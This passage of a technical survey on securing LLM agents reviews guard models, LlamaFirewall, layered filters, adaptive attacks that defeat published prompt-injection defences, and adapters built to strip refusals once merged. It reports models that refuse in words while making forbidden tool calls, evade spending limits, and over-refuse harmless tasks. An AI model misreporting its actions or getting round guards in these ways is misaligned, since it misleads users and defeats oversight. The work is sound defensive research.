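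*StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard of this type, with about 4 billion parameters, that correctly classified 84.8% of individual actions and 83.0% of complete runs. AgentDoG, another guard for agents, judged complete runs better than the general-purpose model it was built from, but individual steps worse. An integrator needs accurate verdicts on individual steps to stop a harmful action in time, but a guard that checks steps one at a time can approve every subtask of a harmful plan.

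Some developers use a second agent as the guard. For example, *guardscope* (2026) describes GuardAgent, which turns a written safety request into program code that checks another agent's actions. Guard agents can be slow. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced TS-Guard, compared TS-Guard with a guard agent called AGrail. In this comparison by TS-Guard's own developers, AGrail took about eight times as long per check and did substantially worse on general tool use.

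### The three scanners in LlamaFirewall

Meta uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of scanners, in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three scanners that read different parts of an agent's work.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans user messages and tool output for explicit jailbreak wording, such as text telling a model to disregard its instructions. The first PromptGuard was also meant to detect subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's request. On Meta's private English test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 21.2% for the first version, but the 97.5% figure doesn't cover those subtler attempts.

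AlignmentCheck handles the subtler cases. It has a large general-purpose model judge whether the agent's newest action serves the user's request, given the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. The harness withholds tool output from this model because an injection there could hijack the guard as well as the agent. AlignmentCheck also instructs the model to let doubtful actions pass. In one published record, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, a noticeable delay if the harness runs a check at every step.

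In one of Meta's examples, a travel-planning agent reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. PromptGuard may detect the instruction from its wording and discard the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck may flag that the agent has started summarizing the chat instead of planning the trip.

The third scanner, CodeShield, searches the code an agent writes for known insecure patterns, without using a language model. Suppose a coding agent copies a database query from a popular post, and the query would let outsiders run their own commands on the database. The insecure query is an honest mistake, so there is no attack for PromptGuard to detect, but CodeShield can reject the code and make the agent rewrite it. Meta's researchers tested CodeShield on 50 hand-labelled samples in each of several programming languages. Its warnings were correct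 96% of the time, and it found 79% of the insecure code.

### What the scanners stopped in replayed attacks

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two scanners on AgentDojo, separately and together. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

| Scanners | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
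| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

In this test, the researchers ran LlamaFirewall's scanners over saved records of ten models from AgentDojo's public leaderboard, all attacked with the same kind of injection. The agents did not have LlamaFirewall switched on when the records were made. The researchers counted an attack as prevented if a scanner flagged a record in which it had worked, and a task as failed if a scanner flagged a successful harmless run. The test therefore left out attackers trying again after a block and agents recovering from a false alarm.

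The table also shows how much the scanners overlap in the attacks they miss. PromptGuard alone stopped 57% of the successful attacks, but it stopped only about 39% of those that AlignmentCheck had missed. If the two scanners' misses had been independent, the attack success rate with both running would have been about 1.2% instead of 1.75%. The agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks with both scanners than with none.

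AlignmentCheck's performance also depends on the model it runs on. These results used Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers substituted much smaller Llama models, the scanner still blocked attacks but also stopped much legitimate work. An integrator who uses a smaller model shouldn't expect the published balance between safety and usefulness.

### NVIDIA's recipe for open models

LlamaFirewall leaves the backbone model unchanged. In *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe*, NVIDIA proposes both training the model and adding safeguards around it, in three stages. In the build stage, a developer tests an open model on harmful prompts and runs garak, a scanner that tries known attacks. The developer then trains the model on safe responses written by the model itself or a closely related one, repeats the tests, and checks ordinary accuracy. In the deploy stage, the developer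 puts a model that meets the company's thresholds into a packaged service. In the run stage, a toolkit called NeMo Guardrails can place guard models around the deployed model to screen for harmful content, off-topic conversations and jailbreaks.

NVIDIA reports that the recipe raised an open model's content-safety score from 88% to 94% and its security score from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. These vendor-reported figures compare the model before and after the build-stage training. They don't measure the guard models added later or any complete agent. The security score is the share of garak's probes on which the model did better than average, so 63% doesn't mean that the model blocked 63% of attacks.

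An NVIDIA guard model served as the judge in part of the content-safety test. If the guard that later protects the product has similar blind spots, it will let through the same unsafe outputs that the test missed. NVIDIA acknowledges that some risk remains after training and gives this as a reason for adding protection at run time.

### The same attack at different stages of an agent

In a later paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) consider the agent as a whole. They call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how models, tools and data interact. They argue that even a model's harmless habit can become a risk inside a larger workflow.

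The case study is AI-Q, an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarizes what it finds, refines the summary and formats a report. It follows a fixed sequence of steps and its tools can only search, so it is simpler and less dangerous than an agent that sends email. The researchers inserted hostile text into the user's request or the search results, then measured its effect at three later stages. They tried 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios and ran every combination five times, for 2,310 runs. They gave each result a risk score from 0 (the attack had no effect) to 1 (it fully succeeded).

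The average score for hostile text in the search results fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the score for harmful requests from the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. This may be because each rewrite brings the report back to the user's topic, which removes stray material from web pages but doesn't help when the topic itself is harmful. Testing only the summarizing step would have greatly overstated the danger that hostile text in the search results posed to the final report.

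These scores are approximate. A language model did much of the scoring, and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76.8% of a sample of 99 final reports.

Ghosh and colleagues then told the model used in the last step not to include unrelated links or phrases. This halved the average risk in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in every scenario. They concluded that prompt instructions can't provide enough protection by themselves.

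In a separate experiment, researchers wrote 2,200 harmful research requests in 11 categories, many disguised as serious scientific questions. They put Qwen3Guard, a very small guard model from Alibaba, at the final stage and added safety rules to the prompts of two earlier stages. The attack success rate fell from 24.0% to 3.7%. This result is for the guard and the safety rules together, so an integrator who adopts only the guard should expect less protection. The researchers also say that requests involving personal information or unauthorized advice may need further layers.

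The researchers deliberately did not use the guard model, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether attacks succeeded. On the undefended agent's reports, a general-purpose model rated 24% of the attacks as successful, while Qwen3Guard rated 21% as successful. Either the general-purpose model was too strict, or Qwen3Guard missed some harmful reports and would have made the agent look safer than it was.

### The arithmetic of several layers

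Many integrators use more than one guard in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule behind this hope. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three filters that each miss 5% of attacks would then let through

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

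If three filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in 20 gets through. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in both cases.

For two filters, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

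Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the filters miss exactly the same attacks. If both filters miss 5% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 0.25% at ρ = 0 and about 2.3%, nine times as high, at ρ = 0.43.

A correlation of 0.43 is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that value as the median for pairs of language models that judge agents' actions, when a referral to a human counts as a miss. Yang tested four such judges and a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guard should block. With referrals counted as catches, two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1.1% if their misses had been independent. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%,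 but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The pair of judges comes to about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge come to about 2.1.

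The guard that scores best alone may therefore add little to an existing stack. When Yang added a package of cloud-computing rules to the rule set, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the package caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Some of the overlap between judges probably comes from actions that are hard for any guard to classify. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so it is unclear from the data how much comes from similarities between the judges.

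The experiment had no adaptive attacker, which would make fixed rules much less effective, since anyone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rule set missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from areas it wasn't written for. Yang also found that the provider had silently substituted a different version of one judge in 50 of 112 batches. After a substitution like this, an integrator's earlier measurement of the overlap between two guards might not apply to the pair now running.

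Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One safeguard, a classifier that read the model's internal activity, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts that an attack had optimized. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference to one kind of attack, but a guard model lowered its success rate from 74% to 3%. The guard let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which had a thirtieth of the search budget.

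The researchers also tried to predict the full stack's attack success rate from tests of its individual components. The actual rate was higher than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell which was higher.

### False alarms over a long task

For a filter in front of a chatbot, one false alarm in a hundred messages may be tolerable. An agent gives the same filter many more chances to interrupt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, independently each time, the chance of at least one interruption in a task with 50 calls is

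1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

With three such filters, the chance of an interruption rises to about 78% if their false alarms are independent, but stays at 39% if all three flag the same calls. Independence between filters therefore reduces misses but increases interruptions. To leave 95% of 50-call tasks uninterrupted, the three filters together could flag only about one harmless call in a thousand.

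Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often their seven safeguards blocked harmless text. They set the adjustable ones to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but that rate didn't hold for other collections of harmless text. When the safeguards were stacked, they refused 83% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, compared with the 60% expected from their separate results.

A harness can ask the user to approve a flagged call instead of stopping the task. This is less disruptive, but it depends on the user reading each request. Ghosh and colleagues list reviewer overload and fatigue among the risks of agent systems.

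### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, is the broadest test of whether such defences hold when attackers adapt to them. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

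The 12 defences were of four kinds. Three relied on prompt wording, and adaptive attacks succeeded against each of them at least 95% of the time. Another three, including Meta SecAlign, relied on extra training, and attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time. Two used a test that the attacker was assumed not to know about. One, MELON, failed in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

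The remaining four were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Google's Model Armor and PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PromptGuard is the scanner that had cut successful attacks by 57% in Meta's replay test. Many of the successful injections didn't look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

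More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These tests were demanding because the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker may not be able to see, and the researchers didn't limit themselves to a realistic budget. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so their rates can't be used to rank the defences. They didn't test AlignmentCheck. Still, readers could not have predicted these results from the near-zero rates in the original papers.

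Using several layers can still help. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is dependable enough, so high safety usually requires several protections that can compensate for each other's failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula supports a modest version of this argument. A second filter lowers the attack success rate if it blocks any attacks the first one misses, even if their misses are correlated. An attacker who has to get past both may also need more attempts, which costs money and gives the defender more chances to notice the attack.

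The strength of this reply depends on which layers the integrator chooses. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns against using a model to guard itself, since an input that fools the agent may also fool its guard. Yang's results suggest that even judges from different vendors can miss many of the same things, and that plain rules may be a better second layer than another language model.

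## Models that refuse in conversation but act when given tools

Hardened models and guards protect against attackers who plant or disguise text. When a user openly asks for something harmful, integrators mostly rely on the backbone model to refuse. The model's supplier can use a chat benchmark to show how often it refuses, but that benchmark doesn't score the tool calls that an agent built on the model also makes.

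Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on examples of text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this on a very small scale, fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. Commercial developers use far more data and also train on rankings of competing answers, but the principle is similar. The training makes sentences like "I can't help with that" more likely after a harmful request, and helpful sentences less likely.

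None of the 160 training examples contains a tool call. A model might learn from them to avoid assisting with harm in general, or it might learn only how to begin a reply. A tool call is also text, but it has a different form. Unlike a harmful paragraph, which a user can ignore, a bank transfer takes effect when the harness runs the call.

In 2024, researchers running the BrowserART tests used reworded prompts to get a browser agent based on GPT-4o to attempt 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. That year, researchers also found models "surprisingly compliant" when testing them on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with tools, as Cartagena and Teixeira report in *Mind the GAP* (2026).

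### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request has a plain chat version, a version for a model with five tools for that field, and a third version that adds pressure or jailbreak-style wording to the tool version. The harness has no memory or planning module, and it records the model's tool calls without running them.

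Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, determine whether a call is unsafe. For example, a call breaks a rule if it requests protected patient data, or if its approval field is empty or contains something like "skip_approval". The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, so false alarms explain little of the result. Claude Opus 5 judged which chat replies were refusals.

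The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools and the requests used normal wording, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289 (51.9%). With the added pressure, the number rose to 190 (65.7%), the largest gap in the study.

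| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, normal wording | Divergence, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as large. Command R's figure was low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, not because it showed good judgment. Every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

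Compared with a neutral prompt, safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### What restoring the refusal signal repaired

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. While a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model's first output token, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and took the difference:

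r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Each μ is an average, and the division scales r to length 1. The strength of the refusal signal is the amount of a prompt's activation that lies along r. Earlier research had found that removing such a direction could stop chat models from refusing.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the same request came with tools. Llama showed no measurable drop. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. This means a randomly chosen unsafe run has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe run 76% to 86% of the time.

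The researchers tested whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls by restoring it to its chat value during the tool run. This removed 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It removed 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made only about 39 unsafe calls in 300 prompts. In most of the repaired cases, the model made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

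Making the signal stronger than its chat value made the models much less useful. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of calls for harmless requests. In Qwen, the equivalent setting turned half of the outputs into repetitive or meaningless text.

r may not capture refusal cleanly. Removing it from chat runs should have made the models refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Llama had a divergence of 22.9% without any weakening of the signal, so something else must also be involved. Some of the gap between chat and tool runs could also come from the wording of the prompts, since the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts don't mention any.

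### Tool access as a cause

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) controlled for wording by giving a model identical prompts and rules with and without tools. The rules limited bank transfers to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, a user asked the model to move $2,000 as an "internal correction". Without tools, the model replied that the sum exceeded the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

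Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B had rates of 0% and 76%. In text-only replies, Llama complied perfectly, but Mistral recommended a violation in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both. The experiment covers only two models and one task. Its users want ordinary transfers, so it tests obedience to an operator's rule more than refusal of a harmful request.

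Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the requests that needed arithmetic when Yu and colleagues blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when they let transfers through. They conclude that counting only completed harm misses many attempts. The point is sound, but this comparison is hard to interpret because letting transfers through should have turned most attempts into completed violations.

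In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing a model tools separately from the effect of telling it to use them. They gave eight open models the AgentHarm requests word for word and changed only the surrounding instructions. A system prompt that described an agent but offered no tools made little consistent difference. When the relevant tools were visible, all eight models refused less, even though the instructions told them to answer in prose. Qwen3-32B's refusal rate fell from 96.8% in chat to 73.0% with visible tools, and to 29.5% with an instruction to act. Depending on the model, visible tools alone accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, or 23% to 62% after the researchers removed a conflicting line in the system prompt about making tool calls.

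A direction computed from the models' chat activations still separated harmful from harmless tool prompts, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But the harm signal had to be considerably stronger than in chat before a model with tools became more likely to refuse than to act. The models therefore tended to refuse requests with a weak harm signal in chat but respond to them with a tool call when they had tools.

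This complicates the explanation in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Both groups compute their direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, though Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw activations shift along it when tools were present, but no more than along randomly chosen directions. So some of the weakening that Gupta and colleagues measured could be a general effect of adding tools to a prompt. The two groups used different prompts and mostly different models, so this remains uncertain.

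Refusals were also easier to break when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that Llama 3.1 70B refused both in chat and with tools, and used an automated search to find small changes that would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke every tool refusal and none of the chat refusals. They couldn't determine which stage of training causes the difference.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

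Sometimes a model refuses a request in its reply but carries it out with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools in six regulated fields. In one run, a model called tools to fetch and export the forbidden records, then replied that it had to follow data protection protocols. A user who read only the reply would have thought the data was safe.

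GPT-5.2 was the model that most often refused in writing while also making a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of its written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorized, the six models still did this in 219 runs. The researchers scored the final reply, which comes after the calls, so in some of these runs the model may have refused only after seeing the data.

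Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under a neutral prompt, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Most of this lead came from Claude using tools less, as it made no calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. As with Command R, an integrator who needs an agent to use tools would benefit much less from the model's caution than they might expect from the 80% rate.

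Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a deterministic control that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. It reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

### Why a study of image tools found a smaller effect

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. In a typical case, the user sends a photograph of a pickpocket at work and asks how to do the same. The agent can zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it before answering. With these tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

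| Study | Requests | What counts as a failure | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful, reworded for tools | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | 10% to 52% of refused requests, up to 66% under pressure |
| Yu and colleagues | Ordinary transfers over a limit | Attempted or completed violation | Violations in 0% to 85% of requests |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Harmful, identical text | Call to the harmful tool | Refusal rate down 16 to 84 points |
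| Takehi and colleagues | Harmful questions about images | Harmful final answer | Failures up 2 to 13 points |

The results differ partly because Gupta and colleagues divide by the number of requests refused in chat, while Takehi and colleagues compare rates over all requests. Qwen3-14B's 51.9% corresponds to 39% of all harmful requests. A divergence score also can't fall below zero, because it leaves out requests that the model answered in chat but handled safely with tools. A difference in rates includes those requests, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

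The studies also differ in their tools. A zoom tool can't take a harmful action, so the harmful output in the image study is still a written answer, which refusal training covers. In the other three studies, the tool call itself is the forbidden act. The image study also used stronger models on average, though GPT-5.2's results in *Mind the GAP* suggest that a strong model can still make many forbidden calls.

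Takehi and colleagues found that a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as the real one (34.2% and 34.0%), so the content of the tool results was probably not the main cause. Failures became more common as the agent made more tool calls. When the harness repeated the user's request and image just before the final answer, failures fell by 7.6% on average. The researchers suggest that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. An integrator could easily add the same reminder, but it would come too late to prevent a harmful action earlier in the task.

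The size of the effect also depends on the product. In Google's Gemini 3 Flash, turning on a built-in mode that uses image tools raised the failure rate from 33.1% to 48.2%.

### Training that reaches the tool call

Refusal training on text sometimes reduces harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues gave seven open models a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models initially called the tool for 8% to 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then gave the models additional refusal training on 160 text examples, none involving a tool. Mistral Nemo's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. After this training, these three models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

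The recipe damaged the other four models. Two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama 3.2 3B's harmless calls fell to 80.7%. The researchers trained each model once, so another run might turn out differently. The tool could only read pages, so the result may not extend to tools that send money or delete files. Even in the successful cases, the models still made many harmful calls, and Llama 3.1 8B made them for roughly half of the requests.

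Declining to call a tool doesn't make an agent safe either. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67.2%, mostly from its training data. A test that measured only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models.

A more direct approach is to train the model to choose between acting and refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method from Microsoft Research. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can then write a separate safety check that considers, for example, whether the action is reversible. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task and gives a reason.

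For training, the agent attempts each task four times, and another language model compares the attempts in pairs. Each attempt t_i receives the score

R(t_i) = Σ_{j≠i} P(t_i, t_j)

where P is 1 if the judge prefers t_i to t_j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is 3. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, with smaller adjustments for correct formatting and length. The comparison lets the judge reward timing. An agent that refuses at once should beat one that follows a hostile instruction for three steps and then stops, although neither finishes the task.

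On AgentHarm, MOSAIC halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09, and raised its refusal of harmful tasks from 74% to 87%. The model's refusal of harmless tasks also rose, from 13% to 15%. Both of MOSAIC's special features contributed, since the model refused only 59% of harmful tasks without the separate safety check and 79% when the judge scored each attempt individually.

The two other models gained less safety, if any. Phi-4 had refused 43% of harmless tasks, and MOSAIC reduced this to 19%, but the model also refused fewer harmful tasks (88%, down from 94%). Hostile instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. Qwen3-4B got better at finishing tasks and resisting such instructions, but it refused 23% of harmless AgentHarm tasks, up from 13%. It wrote a safety check in only 0.1% of its turns, so its gains must have come from some other part of the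 training. The developers measured all of these figures themselves, on fixed benchmarks with no attacker who adapts to the method.

### Choosing a backbone model with a chat score

A chat safety score is reasonable evidence about what an agent will write to its users. In the image study, the five models that failed least often in chat also failed least often with tools. An integrator building a research assistant that only reads and reports could use such a score to shortlist models.

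Ranking models by chat refusal rate is much less useful for an agent that acts. In experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B each refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat. With tools and an instruction to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%. A low chat refusal rate isn't a safe basis for rejecting a model either. Ministral 3 8B had the lowest rate of the eight models in chat, but with tools it refused more often than both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. The chat rate is best read as an optimistic estimate of the rate with tools, since all eight of these models and all 11 in the image study refused less often with tools.

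The integrator can measure the rest directly by running each candidate in the intended harness, with the intended system prompt and mock versions of the real tools. The test should include harmless tasks and record forbidden calls before any filter blocks them. Such testing can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in model fees for more than 17,000 runs.

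## Adapters that are safe alone and unsafe when merged

An integrator may test a backbone model in its intended harness and then change the model before release. For example, a law firm might add one adapter that teaches the model the firm's writing style and another that improves its arithmetic, then compress the result to run on a laptop. Each step leaves the model with different weights from the ones that were tested.

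### What merging does to the weights

Apart from the scaling factor, an adapter changes a weight matrix W as Meta SecAlign's does:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. When W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 contains about 262,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

To merge two adapters, the integrator adds both products to the same matrix:

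W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Within one layer, the adapters' effects add up, since an input x produces the extra output B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. But a language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so two adapters that each barely affect the model's answers can have a large effect together. Adding up their separate test results does not predict this effect.

Adding adapters together without scaling them down can damage a model even when nobody intends harm. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on maths word problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming problems. When they halved each adapter's contribution, the scores rose to 70.5% and 56.1%. A test report for a merged model therefore needs to state how the integrator scaled the adapters.

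### Two adapters that passed their tests

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) showed that an attacker can make two adapters that seem safe separately but stop a model from refusing harmful requests when a user merges them. In this scenario, the attacker can read the weights of an open backbone model and publish adapters in a public repository, but can't change the backbone, the repository's checks or the user's software. The adapters do useful work, and their documentation might recommend using them together. Once they are merged, harmful requests succeed without the particular word or phrase that a backdoor normally needs in the input.

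Ding tested a pair of adapters on each of three models. One adapter rewrote text in a Shakespearean style, and the other solved maths problems. The table shows attack success rates on the HarmBench benchmark, meaning the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Maths adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
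| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

In five of the six single-adapter tests, the model gave fewer harmful answers than it did with no adapter. A reviewer who tested the adapters one at a time might have concluded they made the model safer. General quality tests wouldn't have raised suspicion either. With both adapters, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 67.8% to 67.4%, and the merged models rarely refused harmless requests.

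On AdvBench, an easier set of harmful requests, the same classifier flagged no answers as harmful from any model with one adapter or none, but flagged 80% to 91% with both. Ding had used other AdvBench requests to make the adapters, so HarmBench is the better test of whether the effect extends to unfamiliar requests. The rates depend heavily on the classifier, but both classifiers showed a large increase after merging. On HarmBench, Gemma's rate rose from 3.1% unmodified to 47.8% merged with the first classifier, and from 25.0% to 90.4% with Llama Guard 3.

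To check whether any merge would have this effect, Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated one trained for coding. The coding adapter alone had an attack success rate of 16.0%, nearly triple the original 5.6%, even though its training was harmless. Adding the style adapter barely changed the rate (16.4%), and adding the maths adapter lowered it to 4.3%. The collapse therefore seems specific to the colluding pair, although one unrelated adapter is a small control group.

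### Why separate tests miss the effect

Two adapters that each pass a safety test can fail it when merged, because their effects can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses harmful requests as long as a certain internal shift stays below 1. Each adapter alone causes a shift of 0.6, so the model still refuses. Together they cause a shift of 1.2, and the model stops refusing. A test that records only whether the model refused gives the same result for a shift of 0.6 as for no shift.

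Ding's measurements partly fit this picture. Adding one adapter left the model about as likely to refuse as before but made harmful answers somewhat more likely. Adding both made harmful answers much more likely and refusals much less likely. A tester who measured these probabilities might have noticed the margin shrinking, though Ding didn't test whether the probabilities distinguish colluding adapters from harmless ones. Real shifts also have many directions, so an unrelated adapter need not move a model closer to the threshold.

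In the illustration, halving both adapters would reduce the combined shift to 0.6 and restore the refusals. This defence isn't dependable, because an attacker can plan for scaling. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of complete models so that the usual kinds of averaging would produce an unsafe model. Merges of the original models gave harmful answers to 1.9% to 24.0% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model family, compared with 71.9% to 85.4% for merges of the altered models. Scaling the merged changes to 0.4 or less of full strength made the attack much weaker, but would probably also weaken the skills the integrator wanted to add.

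The altered models that Li and colleagues describe as safe in isolation are only partly so. The share of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3% in one Llama 2 model, from 8.1% to 29.0% in another, and from 1.0% to 23.3% in a Llama 3 model. One Mistral model also lost 16 points on a knowledge test. An integrator who compared each part with its original could have noticed these changes, so *Colluding LoRA* is stronger evidence that separate tests can miss the problem completely.

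### How many combinations there are

A repository with n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 100 adapters, that is 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 500 harmful requests per test, checking every pair would take about 2.5 million answers, and every triple about 81 million. A repository of 10,000 adapters has about 50 million pairs.

Checking adapters in pairs might not be enough. Ding also made a set of three colluding adapters for Llama 3, which had an average attack success rate of 0.6% separately and 65.4% together. Adding a fourth didn't strengthen the attack, and a user is less likely to install every adapter in a larger set.

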